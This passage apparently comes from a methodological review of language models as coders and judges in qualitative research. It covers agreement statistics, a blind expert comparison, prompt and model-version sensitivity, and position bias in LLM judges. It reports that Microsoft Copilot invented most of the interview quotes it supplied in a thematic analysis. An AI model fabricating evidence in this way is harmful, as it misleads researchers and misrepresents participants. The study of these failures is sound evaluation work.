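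They also found that a model giving random labels can pass when human alpha is below 0.1, because there is so little agreement for it to reduce. They recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. A model can also pass when compared with a mixed group of people but fail to represent some of them. Four models passed on a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, but three of them failed when compared only with Latinx annotators. Only Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, passed in all 13 demographic groups. A social scientist coding something like racism would have good reason to run the test separately for each group.

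### An expert who did not know the source

To find out whether coders share a bias, someone outside the team has to look at their work. *Agreement Is Not Quality*, from July 2026, did this for 2,560 messages from conversations between educators and an AI assistant for schools. The codebook had 72 codes for things like grading and lesson planning, and a message could have several codes or none. Three people trained in education coded the messages after three rounds of practice and discussion. Five models coded the same messages with the full codebook, including definitions the human coders had written.

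The models did badly by the usual measure. On about 285 messages that all three people coded, the people's average Jaccard similarity with each other was 0.52. The models' average similarity with the people was 0.30, ranging from 0.23 for GPT-4o to 0.34 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Two coders who each assign two codes and have one in common score 0.33. The models agreed more with each other (0.37 to 0.68) than with the people, so they shared some habits that the people didn't.

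The expert had a doctorate in education, had worked as a schoolteacher and had taken no part in the coding. For each of 855 pairs, the expert saw a message with two sets of codes in random order and could prefer one set, call both adequate or call neither adequate. In 555 pairs, one set came from a person and the other from a model. The expert had a clear preference in 515 of these, and chose the human coding in 265, or 51.5%. If the expert had no overall preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 54% of the time (p = 0.537). The 95% confidence interval runs from 47.0% to 55.9%, so the expert could still have a modest preference for human coding or a slight preference for the models.

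| Model | Decisive pairs against people | Model preferred | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 102 | 58.8% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 102 | 57.8% | 0.137 |
| GPT-5.5 | 106 | 49.1% | 0.923 |
| GPT-4o | 103 | 39.8% | 0.048 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 102 | 37.3% | 0.013 |

*How often the expert preferred each model's codes to a person's.*

The even split depends on which models were compared. By these figures, the top three won 171 of 310 decisive pairs (55%), while GPT-4o and Claude Haiku won 79 of 205 (39%), so a study of either group alone would have found a less even split. The evidence on any single model is weaker than the table might suggest. Only the two losing models have p-values below 0.05, and neither would remain below that threshold after a strict correction for testing five models.

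### Ranking people and models together

The study also used the expert's choices to rank all eight coders with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for turning the results of paired contests into scores. Sports statisticians use it to rank teams that haven't all played each other equally often. Each coder i has a score a_i, and the probability that the expert prefers coder i's codes to coder j's is

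P(i beats j) = exp(a_i) / (exp(a_i) + exp(a_j))

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the expert's choices most probable. There are 801 choices, including some between two language models and some between two people. Only the differences between scores matter, and two coders with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen.

Claude Opus ranked first with a score of 0.351, and the best human coder scored 0.288. These scores imply a 52% chance that the expert would prefer Opus to that coder, calculated as e^0.351 / (e^0.351 + e^0.288). GPT-4o ranked last with −0.524, which implies a 71% chance that the expert would prefer Opus to it. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 ranked above two of the three human coders, and Claude Haiku ranked below all three. GPT-4o won slightly more often than Haiku against the human coders but ranked lower because the ranking also counts comparisons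 between models.

*Agreement Is Not Quality* concludes that the choice of model matters more than the choice between people and models, since the gap between the best and worst models is 14 times the gap between the best model and the best person. This isn't quite a fair comparison, because it compares the full range of the models with the difference between the two top scorers. The advice to test several models on one's own codebook is still sound, since a team that had picked Haiku without testing would probably have got worse coding than its own people produced.

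### Codes on which the expert took sides

The expert's preferences also varied a lot from code to code, which a single score per coder would hide. The researchers calculated how often the expert sided with the set that included a given code when the other set left it out.

| Code | Expert sided with it when a model applied it | Expert sided with it when a person applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a unit | 79% | 0% (three cases) |
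| Inquiry and deep questions | 65% | 23% |
| Research and source analysis | 62% | 33% |
| English language arts skills | 61% | 30% |
| Planning an entire lesson | 56% | 32% |
| Special education | 64% | 64% |
| Using multimedia in teaching | 35% | 71% |
| Tiered scaffolding | 27% | 86% |
| Creating end-of-course assessments | 21% | 75% |

Models tended to apply the codes for multimedia, assessments and tiered scaffolding (adapting support to pupils at different levels) where the expert thought they didn't belong. *Agreement Is Not Quality* suggests that the models missed teaching purposes that the message only implied, much as models in the humanitarian benchmark struggled with needs that refugees didn't name.

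The codes for English skills, lesson planning and unit planning are more surprising. The human coders agreed with each other fairly well on all three, with Jaccard scores from 0.48 to 0.56, yet the expert more often sided with the models. *Agreement Is Not Quality* describes this as a shared conservative bias, meaning that the coders had all learned to use these codes too sparingly. But the coders had settled borderline cases in their practice rounds and may have agreed on narrow definitions for good reasons. The expert had not taken part in those discussions and may have had a broader idea of what counts as, say, an English skill. In that case, the coders were applying the project's concept and the expert a different one. The results fit both explanations, and someone would have to ask the expert and the coders about the disputed messages to find out which is right.

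### How far the blind comparison can be trusted

The result depends on one expert, and the researchers acknowledge that another might have sided with the human coders. With only one judge, they also couldn't measure how consistent such judgements are. Careless or inconsistent choices would push every comparison towards 50%, making people and models look equally good. The expert's choices can't have been mostly noise, because GPT-4o did much worse than Opus, but noise could still explain some of the apparent equality between people and models.

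The expert may also have preferred more codes per message. The three most successful models assigned between 1.64 and 2.10 codes per message, while people assigned 1.52. GPT-4o, which left about 41% of messages uncoded, came last. This preference can't fully explain the results, since the expert often rejected the models' extra uses of tiered scaffolding, but it could have given an advantage to models that assigned more codes.

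The results for individual codes are much less certain than the overall result. Half of the codes had 18 or fewer contested pairs. If the expert chose the set containing a particular code in 11 of 18 pairs, or 61%, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 36% to 83%. With dozens of codes, some will show large differences by chance. The expert also chose between whole sets, so the other codes in a set could explain the choice. The study's division of the codebook between models and people relies partly on these figures, and all of these results come from one codebook and one kind of text. Another team would need new data before using the same division.

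Two of the paper's seven authors list their affiliation as Colleague AI, a company that makes AI tools for teachers. The company's team page also lists the paper's last author, Min Sun of the University of Washington, as a co-founder, and another author as head of product and research. These ties are a good reason to want a replication by a team without a commercial interest, with several experts and a codebook from another field. They don't make the findings wrong, and the study reports plenty of poor results for models.

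### Learning from disagreement

Researchers traditionally treated disagreement between annotators as noise, but a growing body of work treats it as evidence that a text is ambiguous or that people interpret it differently (*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, 2026). In *Beyond Agreement* (2025), Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger argue that consensus alone cannot validate labels for complex and subjective educational data. *Agreement Is Not Quality* builds on their proposal to use disagreement as information. In practice, that means asking what a disagreement shows about the text or the codebook before deciding who made a mistake.

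Nakamura and colleagues found that models tend to disagree more, both with people and with one another, on texts that divide human coders. They took two of their three human coders at a time and separated the texts on which the pair agreed from those on which it split. In the seven political science studies where the human coders agreed most, the models matched the third coder on about 89% of the texts where the pair agreed and 66% of those where it split. The researchers measured disagreement among the 13 models as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that apply the code, so it is 0 when all models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. In the same seven studies, it averaged 0.075 on texts where people were unanimous and 0.250 where they were split, which is about the value when two of the 13 models dissent.

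Some of this disagreement comes from the codebook, and clearer instructions can reduce it. Nakamura and colleagues clarified the definitions for a code about the domestic politics of an adversary state and added rules for mixed cases. Alpha among the human coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64. The researchers did the human coding themselves and coded the same 100 texts both times, so familiarity must explain some of the improvement. But most of the recent models, which had no memory of the first round, also agreed more closely with the human coders under the new codebook. Two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

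The overlap between human and model disagreement strengthens the case for sending people the texts on which models disagree. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) provides some further support. Three models from different companies coded 825 utterances that experts had already labelled, and their majority answer was less accurate when they disagreed more. Models from different companies also differed much more than models from the same company, so three OpenAI models would be a poor substitute for three from different companies.

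However, a researcher who reviews only disputed texts will miss the errors that all the models share. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, when all five models assigned a code to a message, people also assigned it only 63% of the time. Of the codes that people assigned, 32% were not assigned by any model. Some of those mismatches will be human errors, but the researcher would find out only by also checking a random sample of the texts on which the models agree.

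Not all disagreement is worth preserving. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) points out that some of it comes from annotators who misunderstood what they read. A coder who missed the care worker's sick child has made a mistake, while two coders who disagree about Denise may both be reasonable. A codebook that allows only one label makes these cases look the same.

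Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, propose asking people to mark every answer they consider reasonable. Suppose a person and a model would both accept either support code for the remark about Denise. If each has to choose one, the person might pick co-worker support and the model supervisor support, and they would seem to disagree completely. A forced choice can also hide a real difference in which answers each would accept. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. The model that looked best under the usual validation performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for several reasonable answers.

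Researchers can also include the remaining ambiguity in their results by reporting a range, as Nakamura and colleagues do. If 300 of 1,000 interviews clearly mention short notice, 600 clearly don't and 100 are ambiguous, the share that mention it is between 30% and 40%, assuming the clear cases are coded correctly. For a large collection, people judge ambiguity in a random sample, and the researchers combine those judgements with the models' disagreement to estimate the range for the rest. If half the interviews were ambiguous, the range would be 50 percentage points wide, and it would be better to revise the codebook.

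## Finding themes without a codebook

In inductive work the model has to create the codes as well as apply them, so a researcher can't score it by counting matches with a fixed list. Suppose a researcher groups several care workers' remarks under the theme "favours buy silence", while a model puts some of those remarks under "support from colleagues" and the rest under "reluctance to complain". The model has found both parts of the pattern but missed the connection between them, and how to score that is unclear.

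*Position* (2025), a paper on analysing clinical transcripts, describes the general problem that one model theme may correspond to several human themes, while some human themes have no counterpart at all. Jeldtoft and Yousef (2026) note in *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* that no single set of themes is correct independently of what the researcher wants to know, so the human themes can't be treated as the only right answer.

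Some researchers have software compare the wording of the two sets of themes and count a match when the similarity exceeds a cut-off. *Advancing the science of qualitative patient preference assessment using large language models* (Grover, Krebs and colleagues, 2026) discusses two earlier studies that show how heavily the results depend on details of the test. A procedure by Mathis and colleagues scored between 0.44 and 0.64 in their own study, with a cut-off of 0.75. When Raza and colleagues tried it on different interviews with a cut-off of 0.82, it scored 0.14. Other researchers ask people to rate the themes, or ignore the themes' names and compare which passages each analysis groups together.

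### Copilot's invented quotes

Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025), in *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, searched for health studies from before 2022 with both a published thematic analysis and published data, and found five. In September 2024 they uploaded each dataset to Microsoft Copilot and used a single prompt to request a complete thematic analysis in no more than 800 words. They asked Copilot to create codes, group them into four to eight themes, count the participants supporting each theme, provide quotes and document the process. Copilot took one to two minutes per dataset. The researchers then searched the data for every quote in Copilot's output and the published articles.

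| Quotes | Published human analyses | Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Word for word | 79.1% | 36.0% |
| Some words changed, same message | 6.2% | 6.5% |
| Not found in the data | 14.8% | 57.5% |

*Averages across the five datasets. One sentence in the article gives 44.5% and 20.5% as the fabrication rates for Copilot and people, but those are standard deviations.*

The averages imply that Copilot supplied 58 quotes in total and fabricated 33. All the fabricated quotes were in four of the five datasets, where they made up three quarters of Copilot's quotes. The fifth dataset, on older workers in health care, accounted for 14 of the 22 accurate quotes.

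The human figure is probably too harsh. Only 15 of the 54 interviews in the study on older workers had been released, so Jowsey and colleagues counted quotes they couldn't find there as potentially fabricated, although many may come from the other 39. But they also couldn't find some quotes from a study whose data had all been released, and its authors didn't reply to their query. In November 2025, Jowsey and colleagues' *Correction* replaced two supplementary tables and a supplementary figure, including the list of quotes. It gives no reason and leaves the percentages in the article unchanged.

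Copilot also took most of its themes and quotes from the first two or three pages of each dataset, though some datasets were over 150 pages long. Perhaps the service passed only the beginning of each file to the model. A language model generates quotes like any other text, so it can produce a plausible quote for an interview it never received.

Copilot did better with themes than with quotes. Its themes overlapped reasonably well with those in three of the five published analyses. For a study of a health programme for adolescents in India, for example, three of its five themes resembled published ones. The other two analyses were discursive, meaning that they examined how social context shapes what people say, and Copilot's prompt hadn't asked for that. Jowsey and colleagues still concluded that they couldn't recommend that version of Copilot for thematic analysis.

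### One interview and one step at a time

De Paoli (2025, *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*) blames the design of the experiment. His paper is mainly a philosophical reply to critics, including the signatories of an open letter that Jowsey also led (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025, *We reject the use of generative artificial intelligence for reflexive qualitative research*), but it includes a new test. He used one of the five datasets, Dunn and colleagues' interviews with 12 parents who have traits of borderline personality disorder and 21 practitioners who work with such parents. Copilot had done very badly on it. Seven of its eight quotes were fabricated, the other was altered, and none of its themes concerned the practitioners.

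In December 2025, De Paoli analysed the data again with GPT-4o, by then an old model. He sent it one interview at a time and asked only for initial codes, each with a short name, a description and a supporting quote. This produced 146 codes for the parents and 115 for the practitioners.

Many of these codes were duplicates, because the model coded each interview without seeing the others and gave the same idea several names. De Paoli's program compared the interviews' code lists in pairs. The model classified each code in one list as matching or not matching each code in the other, based on their names and descriptions. The program merged the duplicates, kept all their quotes, and combined the resulting lists in the same way until one was left. This reduced the parents' codes from 146 to 52 and the practitioners' from 115 to 49.

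In the last step, the model received the merged list and the research question and sorted the codes into themes. It created eight for the parents and six for the practitioners. De Paoli also analysed both groups together, to show that the model could arrange themes and sub-themes. That run began with 273 codes, which merging reduced to 84. The separate runs had begun with 261 codes in total, so the initial coding evidently wasn't the same both times.

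The model didn't follow all its instructions. It left four of the practitioners' codes without a theme, although the prompt said to assign every code. It listed 16 sub-themes when asked for 14, and put one of them under two themes despite an instruction not to. De Paoli regards leftover codes as normal, because people also end up with them. These mistakes are minor, but a researcher would have to notice them.

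His evidence on themes is weaker than his evidence on quotes. He found a counterpart for nine of the 11 published themes, but he did the matching himself, knew which list was which, and relied on the labels and some of the descriptions. He acknowledges this and replies that Jowsey and colleagues also judged by labels. Some matches are convincing, such as "Normalizing parenting" with "Normalization of Parenting Struggles", but others are loose. For example, he paired "Lack of insight" with "Professional Support Challenges", a label that could cover almost anything practitioners find difficult. The two themes without a match were the impact of trauma and connection through shared understanding, though trauma did appear as a sub-theme in the joint run. A better test would have someone outside the project compare the passages behind each theme without knowing which analysis they came from. Dunn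 and colleagues' article has been freely available since 2020, so both GPT-4o and Copilot may have encountered the published themes in training.

De Paoli checked only 21 of the 273 quotes against the transcripts, and traced all 21 to the data. The model had shortened four of them, and in the example he prints, it dropped words from the middle without marking the gap. Jowsey and colleagues would probably have counted these four as modified. If the 21 were a random sample, a fabrication rate of up to about 13% would still be compatible with finding none. But the difference between seven fabricated quotes out of eight and none out of 21 is far too large to be due to chance. De Paoli also found 20 of the model's quotes in Dunn and colleagues' article.

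The re-run therefore shows that a language model can analyse this dataset without inventing evidence. It can't show which change made the difference, because De Paoli used another model, reached it through a program instead of a chat window, split up the data and separated the steps. Some of the improvement was also his own work, since the model produced themes about practitioners after he had given it their interviews separately.

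### How the procedure affects fabrication

The same model can do noticeably better or worse depending on how researchers prompt it. Grover and colleagues used three prompting procedures to have Hermes 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, analyse five focus groups in which cancer patients discussed sharing their health data. Median scores for the overlap between its themes and the published ones ranged from 0.46 to 0.64 over a range of cut-offs. In the best procedure, the researchers told the model to keep looking until it had exhausted the themes in the data. The worst procedure produced findings that the human analysis didn't contain.

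The choice of GPT-4o alone can't explain De Paoli's accurate quotes either. A rapid review from August 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Qualitative Methods in Health Research*, includes reports of GPT-4o fabricating quotes, and of accuracy falling as documents get longer. In *Reflecting on LLM Support in Reflexive Thematic Analysis* (2025), researchers asked a model for direct quotes while developing themes, and it invented some, with page and line numbers. De Paoli asked for each quote together with its code, when the prompt contained the interview it came from. Asking at that point probably helps, though none of these studies tested it separately.

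In *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research*, Hill, Dahil and colleagues (2026) required a verbatim quote and a passage number for every code. They gave a two-hour focus group about an AI health tool to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and QualiGPT, a set of prompts for using ChatGPT in qualitative analysis. Of the 168 passages that the three cited, only two failed to support the code or match the transcript. The average error rate rose to 12.4% when the researchers also counted partial matches and passages of facilitator speech. Most of the errors were facilitator speech, which the models sometimes coded even though the transcript labelled it clearly and the instructions said not to code it.

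Researchers can also build quote checking into their software. The system in *Automated Thematic Analysis for Clinical Qualitative Data* (2026) gives each quote an identifier linked to the speaker's turn in the transcript, so anyone can trace it back. A simple text search will show whether a quote appears in the transcript, but someone still has to read it to decide whether it supports its code.

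### Comparing groupings with the adjusted Rand index

*LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (Bergmann, Gheorghiu and colleagues, August 2026) compared GPT-5.4 with five people on 903 answers to six open questions in a survey of PhD students across Europe. The model proposed codes, assigned them to the answers, proposed broader themes and then sorted the codes into them. The five people did the same job by hand.

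The researchers used the adjusted Rand index to compare results with different labels. It is based on the share of all pairs of answers that two groupings treat alike, either by putting both answers together or by keeping them apart. The index corrects this share for chance with the same formula as kappa.

Suppose a researcher sorts six remarks into two groups, 1–2–3 and 4–5–6, while a model sorts them into 1–2 and 3–4–5–6. Six remarks make 15 pairs. The researcher and the model both put four of these pairs together (1 and 2, and the three pairs among 4, 5 and 6) and keep six apart, so they agree on 10 of 15, or 0.667. With groups of these sizes, random sorting would give an average agreement of 0.507. Correcting for chance gives an index of (0.667 − 0.507) / (1 − 0.507), or about 0.32. Placing one remark differently has lowered the index from 1 to 0.32, though a single remark would matter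 far less among hundreds.

The index doesn't take into account what the groups are called. This makes it suitable for inductive work, but it can also show perfect agreement when a researcher calls a group "favours buy silence" and a model calls the same group "workplace relationships".

| Question | Answers | Codes | Themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making doctoral study more accessible | 266 | 0.44 | no human themes |
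| Improving students' finances | 199 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Improving well-being | 173 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Barriers to mobility or recognition | 146 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Personal experience | 64 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Anything else | 55 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

*Adjusted Rand index between GPT-5.4 and the person who coded each question.*

The scores average 0.61 for codes and 0.54 for themes, with each question weighted equally. The two questions with the most answers make up just over half the data and had the lowest scores for codes, so weighting by the number of answers lowers the average for codes to about 0.56. The equal-weight averages also slightly understate the drop from codes to themes, because the first question has no score for themes. On the other five questions, the average is 0.64 for codes and 0.54 for themes.

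Bergmann and colleagues compare these figures with a value of 0.68 "within human coders", and conclude that the model differs from people by about as much as people typically vary. But the 0.68 compares each person's codes with their own themes, not with another person's coding. The equivalent figure for the model is 0.76. Themes merge codes into larger groups, so even a flawless coder would usually score below 1. Because only one person coded each question, the study can't show whether a second person would have agreed with the first more closely than GPT-5.4 did.

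The coders, who knew which results were the model's, said these broadly matched their own, but two had reservations. The coder of the finance question noticed that the model tended to find meaning in answers that were too unclear to code. The coder of the well-being question thought it read too much into short answers, treated different answers as the same and made themes too broad to be as useful.

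Hill and colleagues did compare models with people. A panel wrote a reference analysis with 14 codes, and researchers rated from 1 to 5 how well each of the other analyses matched it. Analyses by two people who hadn't seen the reference averaged 3.64 and 4.07. Claude's averaged 3.64, QualiGPT's 3.93 and ChatGPT-5's 4.07, so the models fell within the human range. Only ChatGPT-5 passed a formal test of being no more than half a point worse than people, but with 14 codes the test had little power. All the analyses were of a single transcript about AI in health care, a subject that is common in models' training data.

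### Weaknesses that careful use doesn't remove

Copilot invented quotes and missed material on later pages largely because of how the researchers used it. A tendency to generalise has been harder to get rid of. In *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis in Applied Health Services* (2026), people and a model sometimes selected the same quotes, but the model often summarised them too broadly.

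*Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (Parkington, Teferra and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference with GPT-4o on 99 interviews with healthcare workers. The basic version of the model stopped finding new codes after 15 to 20 interviews, while the human analysis took 90 to 99 to reach that point. Stopping earlier doesn't necessarily mean the model was more efficient, because the people produced more detailed codes. Coding with broad codes stops producing new ones sooner, since each new interview fits a code that already exists.

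In Jeldtoft and Yousef's analysis of Danish interviews about family life, the model also produced fewer and broader themes than people did. But the model was Mistral 7B, which is small and old, and it was told to add a theme only when the existing ones didn't cover a pattern, which would favour a short list. Models seem to do better at initial coding. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), evaluators compared initial codes without knowing who had written them, and chose the model's 58 times out of 95.

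Markelius, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations*, tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on interviews with 31 disabled students about robots and voice assistants that offered them support. The model was given the study's purpose and design, read the interviews in four batches, and worked through the phases of thematic analysis in turn. Its themes still grouped the students' remarks quite differently from a human expert's. Agreement was 0.231 on adjusted mutual information, which measures how much knowing a remark's theme in one analysis helps to predict its theme in the other. As with the Rand index, 0 means chance and 1 means identical groupings, but values in between can't be compared between the two measures. The model spread the expert's theme of power dynamics, which concerned who was in control, fairly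 evenly over three of its own themes. But the expert worked alone and used reflexive thematic analysis, so a second person might also have grouped the remarks differently.

One remark from that study shows how a general code can lose detail. A student worried that robots might carry biases "like sexism, racism, and ableism". The expert coded this as "Concern over ableism and other biases", and the model coded it as "Concern about AI bias and discrimination". Software rated these two codes as the most similar pair in the comparison, but the model's code left out ableism, even though the study was of disabled students. Markelius, who knew which code was the model's, rated the risk of misrepresenting the student as high.

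Better prompts may reduce such losses, and human analysts generalise too. But a text search can't detect the losses, because the quote is genuine and the code is accurate but incomplete. In the care worker's interview, "support from colleagues" would be a defensible code for the remark about Denise. Only someone who had read the passage would notice that the code leaves out why the worker keeps quiet.

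## Whether the same text gets the same label

A model coder might assign the care worker's remark about Denise to co-worker support on Monday and to supervisor support on Tuesday. The label could change because the same configuration can give different answers on different runs, the researcher reworded the prompt, the researcher switched to another model, or the provider updated the model. Researchers have tested all four explanations, though some of the best evidence comes from LLM judges rather than model coders.

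### Running the same configuration twice

*Agreement Is Not Quality* ran four of its five models a second time on the educators' messages, with the same prompt and as little randomness as each provider allowed. Depending on the model, between 71.1% and 99.2% of messages got exactly the same codes both times, and kappa between the two runs ranged from 0.871 to 0.995. A single changed code counts as a mismatch, so the lowest percentage makes that model look less consistent than it was. Still, it gave about 720 of the 2,494 messages a different set of codes the second time.

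Models and people assigned identical codes to only 13.5% to 17.6% of messages, so random variation can't explain much of their disagreement. The researchers also point out that the models were more consistent when coding the same messages repeatedly than the human coders were with each other. That isn't a fair comparison, because the human figure measures agreement between different people. The equivalent test would be to have one person code the same messages again some weeks later.

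LLMs label the same text less consistently at higher temperatures. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, cite tests in which LLM judges repeated their verdict over 95% of the time at a temperature of zero, but as little as 70% of the time at 1. However, a low temperature doesn't make the model more certain. Suppose a model gives co-worker support a probability of 51% and supervisor support 49%. At temperature zero it will answer co-worker support almost every time, so the label will look stable even though the two were almost equally likely. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, warns that a temperature of zero hides uncertainty in this way. Running a sample of texts several times at a higher temperature would show which decisions were close.

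### Rewording the prompt

In *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026) tested some common advice about prompts on six open-weight models and four political science tasks. They told the model it was an expert political scientist, asked it to think step by step, or gave it worked examples. On average, none of these changes made much difference, but some had large effects on a particular model and task.

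| Model | Task | Change to the prompt | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Whether speeches present climate impacts as near or distant | Expert role | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 | Same task | Step-by-step reasoning | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Same task | Worked examples | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Whether economic news is positive or negative | Step-by-step reasoning | 0.71 | 0.47 |

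*Some of the largest effects that McLaren and colleagues report.*

The models in this study ran at temperatures between 0.6 and 1, so small differences could be noise, but a fall from 0.57 to 0.23 is too large to be noise. Reasoning before answering improved agreement with people in Dunivin's study and the humanitarian benchmark, but the DeepSeek result on economic news shows that this doesn't hold for every model and task. Worked examples slightly lowered the average scores of GPT OSS and Qwen 3, the two models that had done best without them.

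Even the order of a codebook's entries can change the labels a model gives. He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, had four small open models code news reports for what one political actor did to another. When they reversed the order of the entries for a subset of 312 reports, without changing any name or definition, 21.2% of the labels changed.

Messing found much smaller effects of wording. Three LLM judges rated whether 141 chatbot answers were safe, using several versions of the prompt. Messing estimated that prompt wording on its own contributed less than 0.5% of the variance of the average rating. Another 12.4% came from combinations of prompt and judge, which means that the same rewording shifted different judges' ratings in different directions. The prompts were close paraphrases, with the same task, answer format and amount of reasoning, whereas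 McLaren and colleagues changed what they asked the model to do. Their changes also helped some models and harmed others, and nearly cancelled out on average.

Some apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from failing to extract the model's answer from its response. In a separate test with multiple-choice questions, Messing excluded a prompt that didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, because many of the responses to it were cut off. Prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance without it, but would have accounted for 70% if Messing had included it and counted the cut-off responses as wrong.

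### Switching to another model

A different model came first on each of McLaren and colleagues' four tasks. Average F1 differed by more than 0.15 between the best and worst models, so they regard the choice of model as more important than the style of the prompt. Larger models did not reliably score higher. GPT OSS tied for the best average score although it was the smallest of the six, and the 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 beat the 70-billion-parameter version. The developer had built the different sizes of DeepSeek R1 on different base models, some from the Llama family and some from Qwen. McLaren and colleagues noticed this only when they looked into the odd results, and the model names in the software they used did not show it.

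In Messing's safety ratings, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance. A further 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular answers. A simplified version of Messing's formula shows why coding more texts doesn't solve the problem:

variance of the average = T/N + P/V + J/M + combined effects

T, P and J are the variances due to texts, prompts and models, and N, V and M are the numbers of each used. Coding 10,000 interviews instead of 1,000 makes the first term ten times smaller, but the second and third terms don't change if the researcher still uses one prompt and one model. An ordinary standard error leaves out those two terms. In Messing's applications to safety and political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that accounted for the whole procedure. Standard errors that are too small make false findings more likely.

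Averaging over several models reduces this uncertainty but doesn't show which model is right. Messing notes that finding out requires human labels or questions with known answers.

### Updating the model

Providers release new versions of their models every few months, so a long project may outlast several. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested four successive releases of one model, from MiniMax-M2 to M2.7, on judging which of two answers was better. Accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points from one release to the next, and none of the nine comparisons was statistically significant.

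That is reassuring about accuracy, but the versions may still label individual texts differently. Two versions that each get 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no labels right could disagree on as many as 400 of them, if they make their mistakes on different texts. A researcher who coded half the interviews with each version might then mistake a difference between the versions for a difference between the interviews.

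Norman and colleagues found a much larger effect on one of their benchmarks. They compared three generations of OpenAI models as judges:

| Model | Kappa on MT-Bench | Kappa on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.451 | 0.309 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.451 | 0.487 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 |

Upgrading the model appeared to make no difference on MT-Bench, where the standard is what people preferred, but it nearly doubled kappa on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. A team that changes versions therefore needs to test the new one on its own codebook, because a stable score on another task is weak evidence of how the new version will apply that codebook.

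Providers also change models without announcing it. Norman and colleagues ran all their tests within five weeks, so they couldn't measure this drift. McLaren and colleagues used only open-weight models, partly because a researcher can download one and keep using the same version, whereas a company can alter or withdraw a model it hosts.

### Judges that repeat the same mistake

A model that gives the same label every time may be wrong every time. LLM judges offer a clear example, because researchers can test them by showing the same two answers in both orders. A judge that responds only to content will pick the same answer both times, so over all the pairs it will choose whichever answer comes first exactly half the time. Norman and colleagues define position bias as the distance from one half:

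position bias = |share of verdicts for the answer in first place − 0.5|

They measured the position bias of 21 judges and, for 16 of them, how consistently repeated runs gave the same verdict. Qwen 3 8B had the highest consistency, at 0.992, but also the highest position bias, at 0.192. Excluding ties, it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, though the measure doesn't show which position. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a consistency of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125.

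These were the only two judges with a bias above 0.1, and some had almost none, such as Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.004. But newer models weren't always less biased. GPT-5.4 had a bias of 0.083, against 0.045 for GPT-4o, though Norman and colleagues had turned off GPT-5.4's reasoning, which may have increased its bias. Yang and colleagues also found bias in accurate judges. MiniMax-M2.7 was the most accurate judge on one of their datasets, yet on another it changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they reversed the order of the answers.

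The evidence on length is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and a judge's verdict (below 0.011 for all 21 judges). Yang and colleagues padded answers with harmless filler and measured a bias of roughly 0.13 for the MiniMax models and 0.547 for the smallest Qwen model. Padding is the more direct test because it changes an answer's length but not its content. Filler could still affect the verdicts of a judge that shows no overall preference for long answers.

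Asking the same judge several times and taking a majority vote doesn't remove such biases, because repeated answers from one model are far from independent. If three judges were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. On one of Yang and colleagues' datasets, however, the correlation between errors was 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen models, where 1 means that the votes are always right or wrong together. Larger juries were hardly more accurate than single judges. The seven runs per transcript in the humanitarian benchmark have the same limit, because a model that labels discrimination as a medical need will usually do so all seven times.

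Debates between judges appeared to help more, raising accuracy by up to 32 percentage points when a weak judge debated a strong one. Yang and colleagues don't attribute this improvement to the debate itself, because their software recorded a vote for the first answer when it couldn't read a judge's opening verdict, and didn't log how often this happened.

A judge's ranking on one benchmark also poorly predicts its ranking on another. Ranked by kappa, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, a fall of 15 places, although the paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14. One reason is that all 21 judges had kappas between 0.376 and 0.511 on MT-Bench, so small differences decided the order. On JudgeBench, kappa ranged from 0.271 to 0.875.

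Percentage agreement is misleading here too. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 84.9% of MT-Bench comparisons, but its kappa was only 0.511. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't explain all of it. They put chance agreement at about a third, which would give a kappa of about 0.77 for 84.9% agreement. The percentage leaves out the pairs that people called ties, and the judges probably did badly on those.

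### The codebook's definition or the model's own

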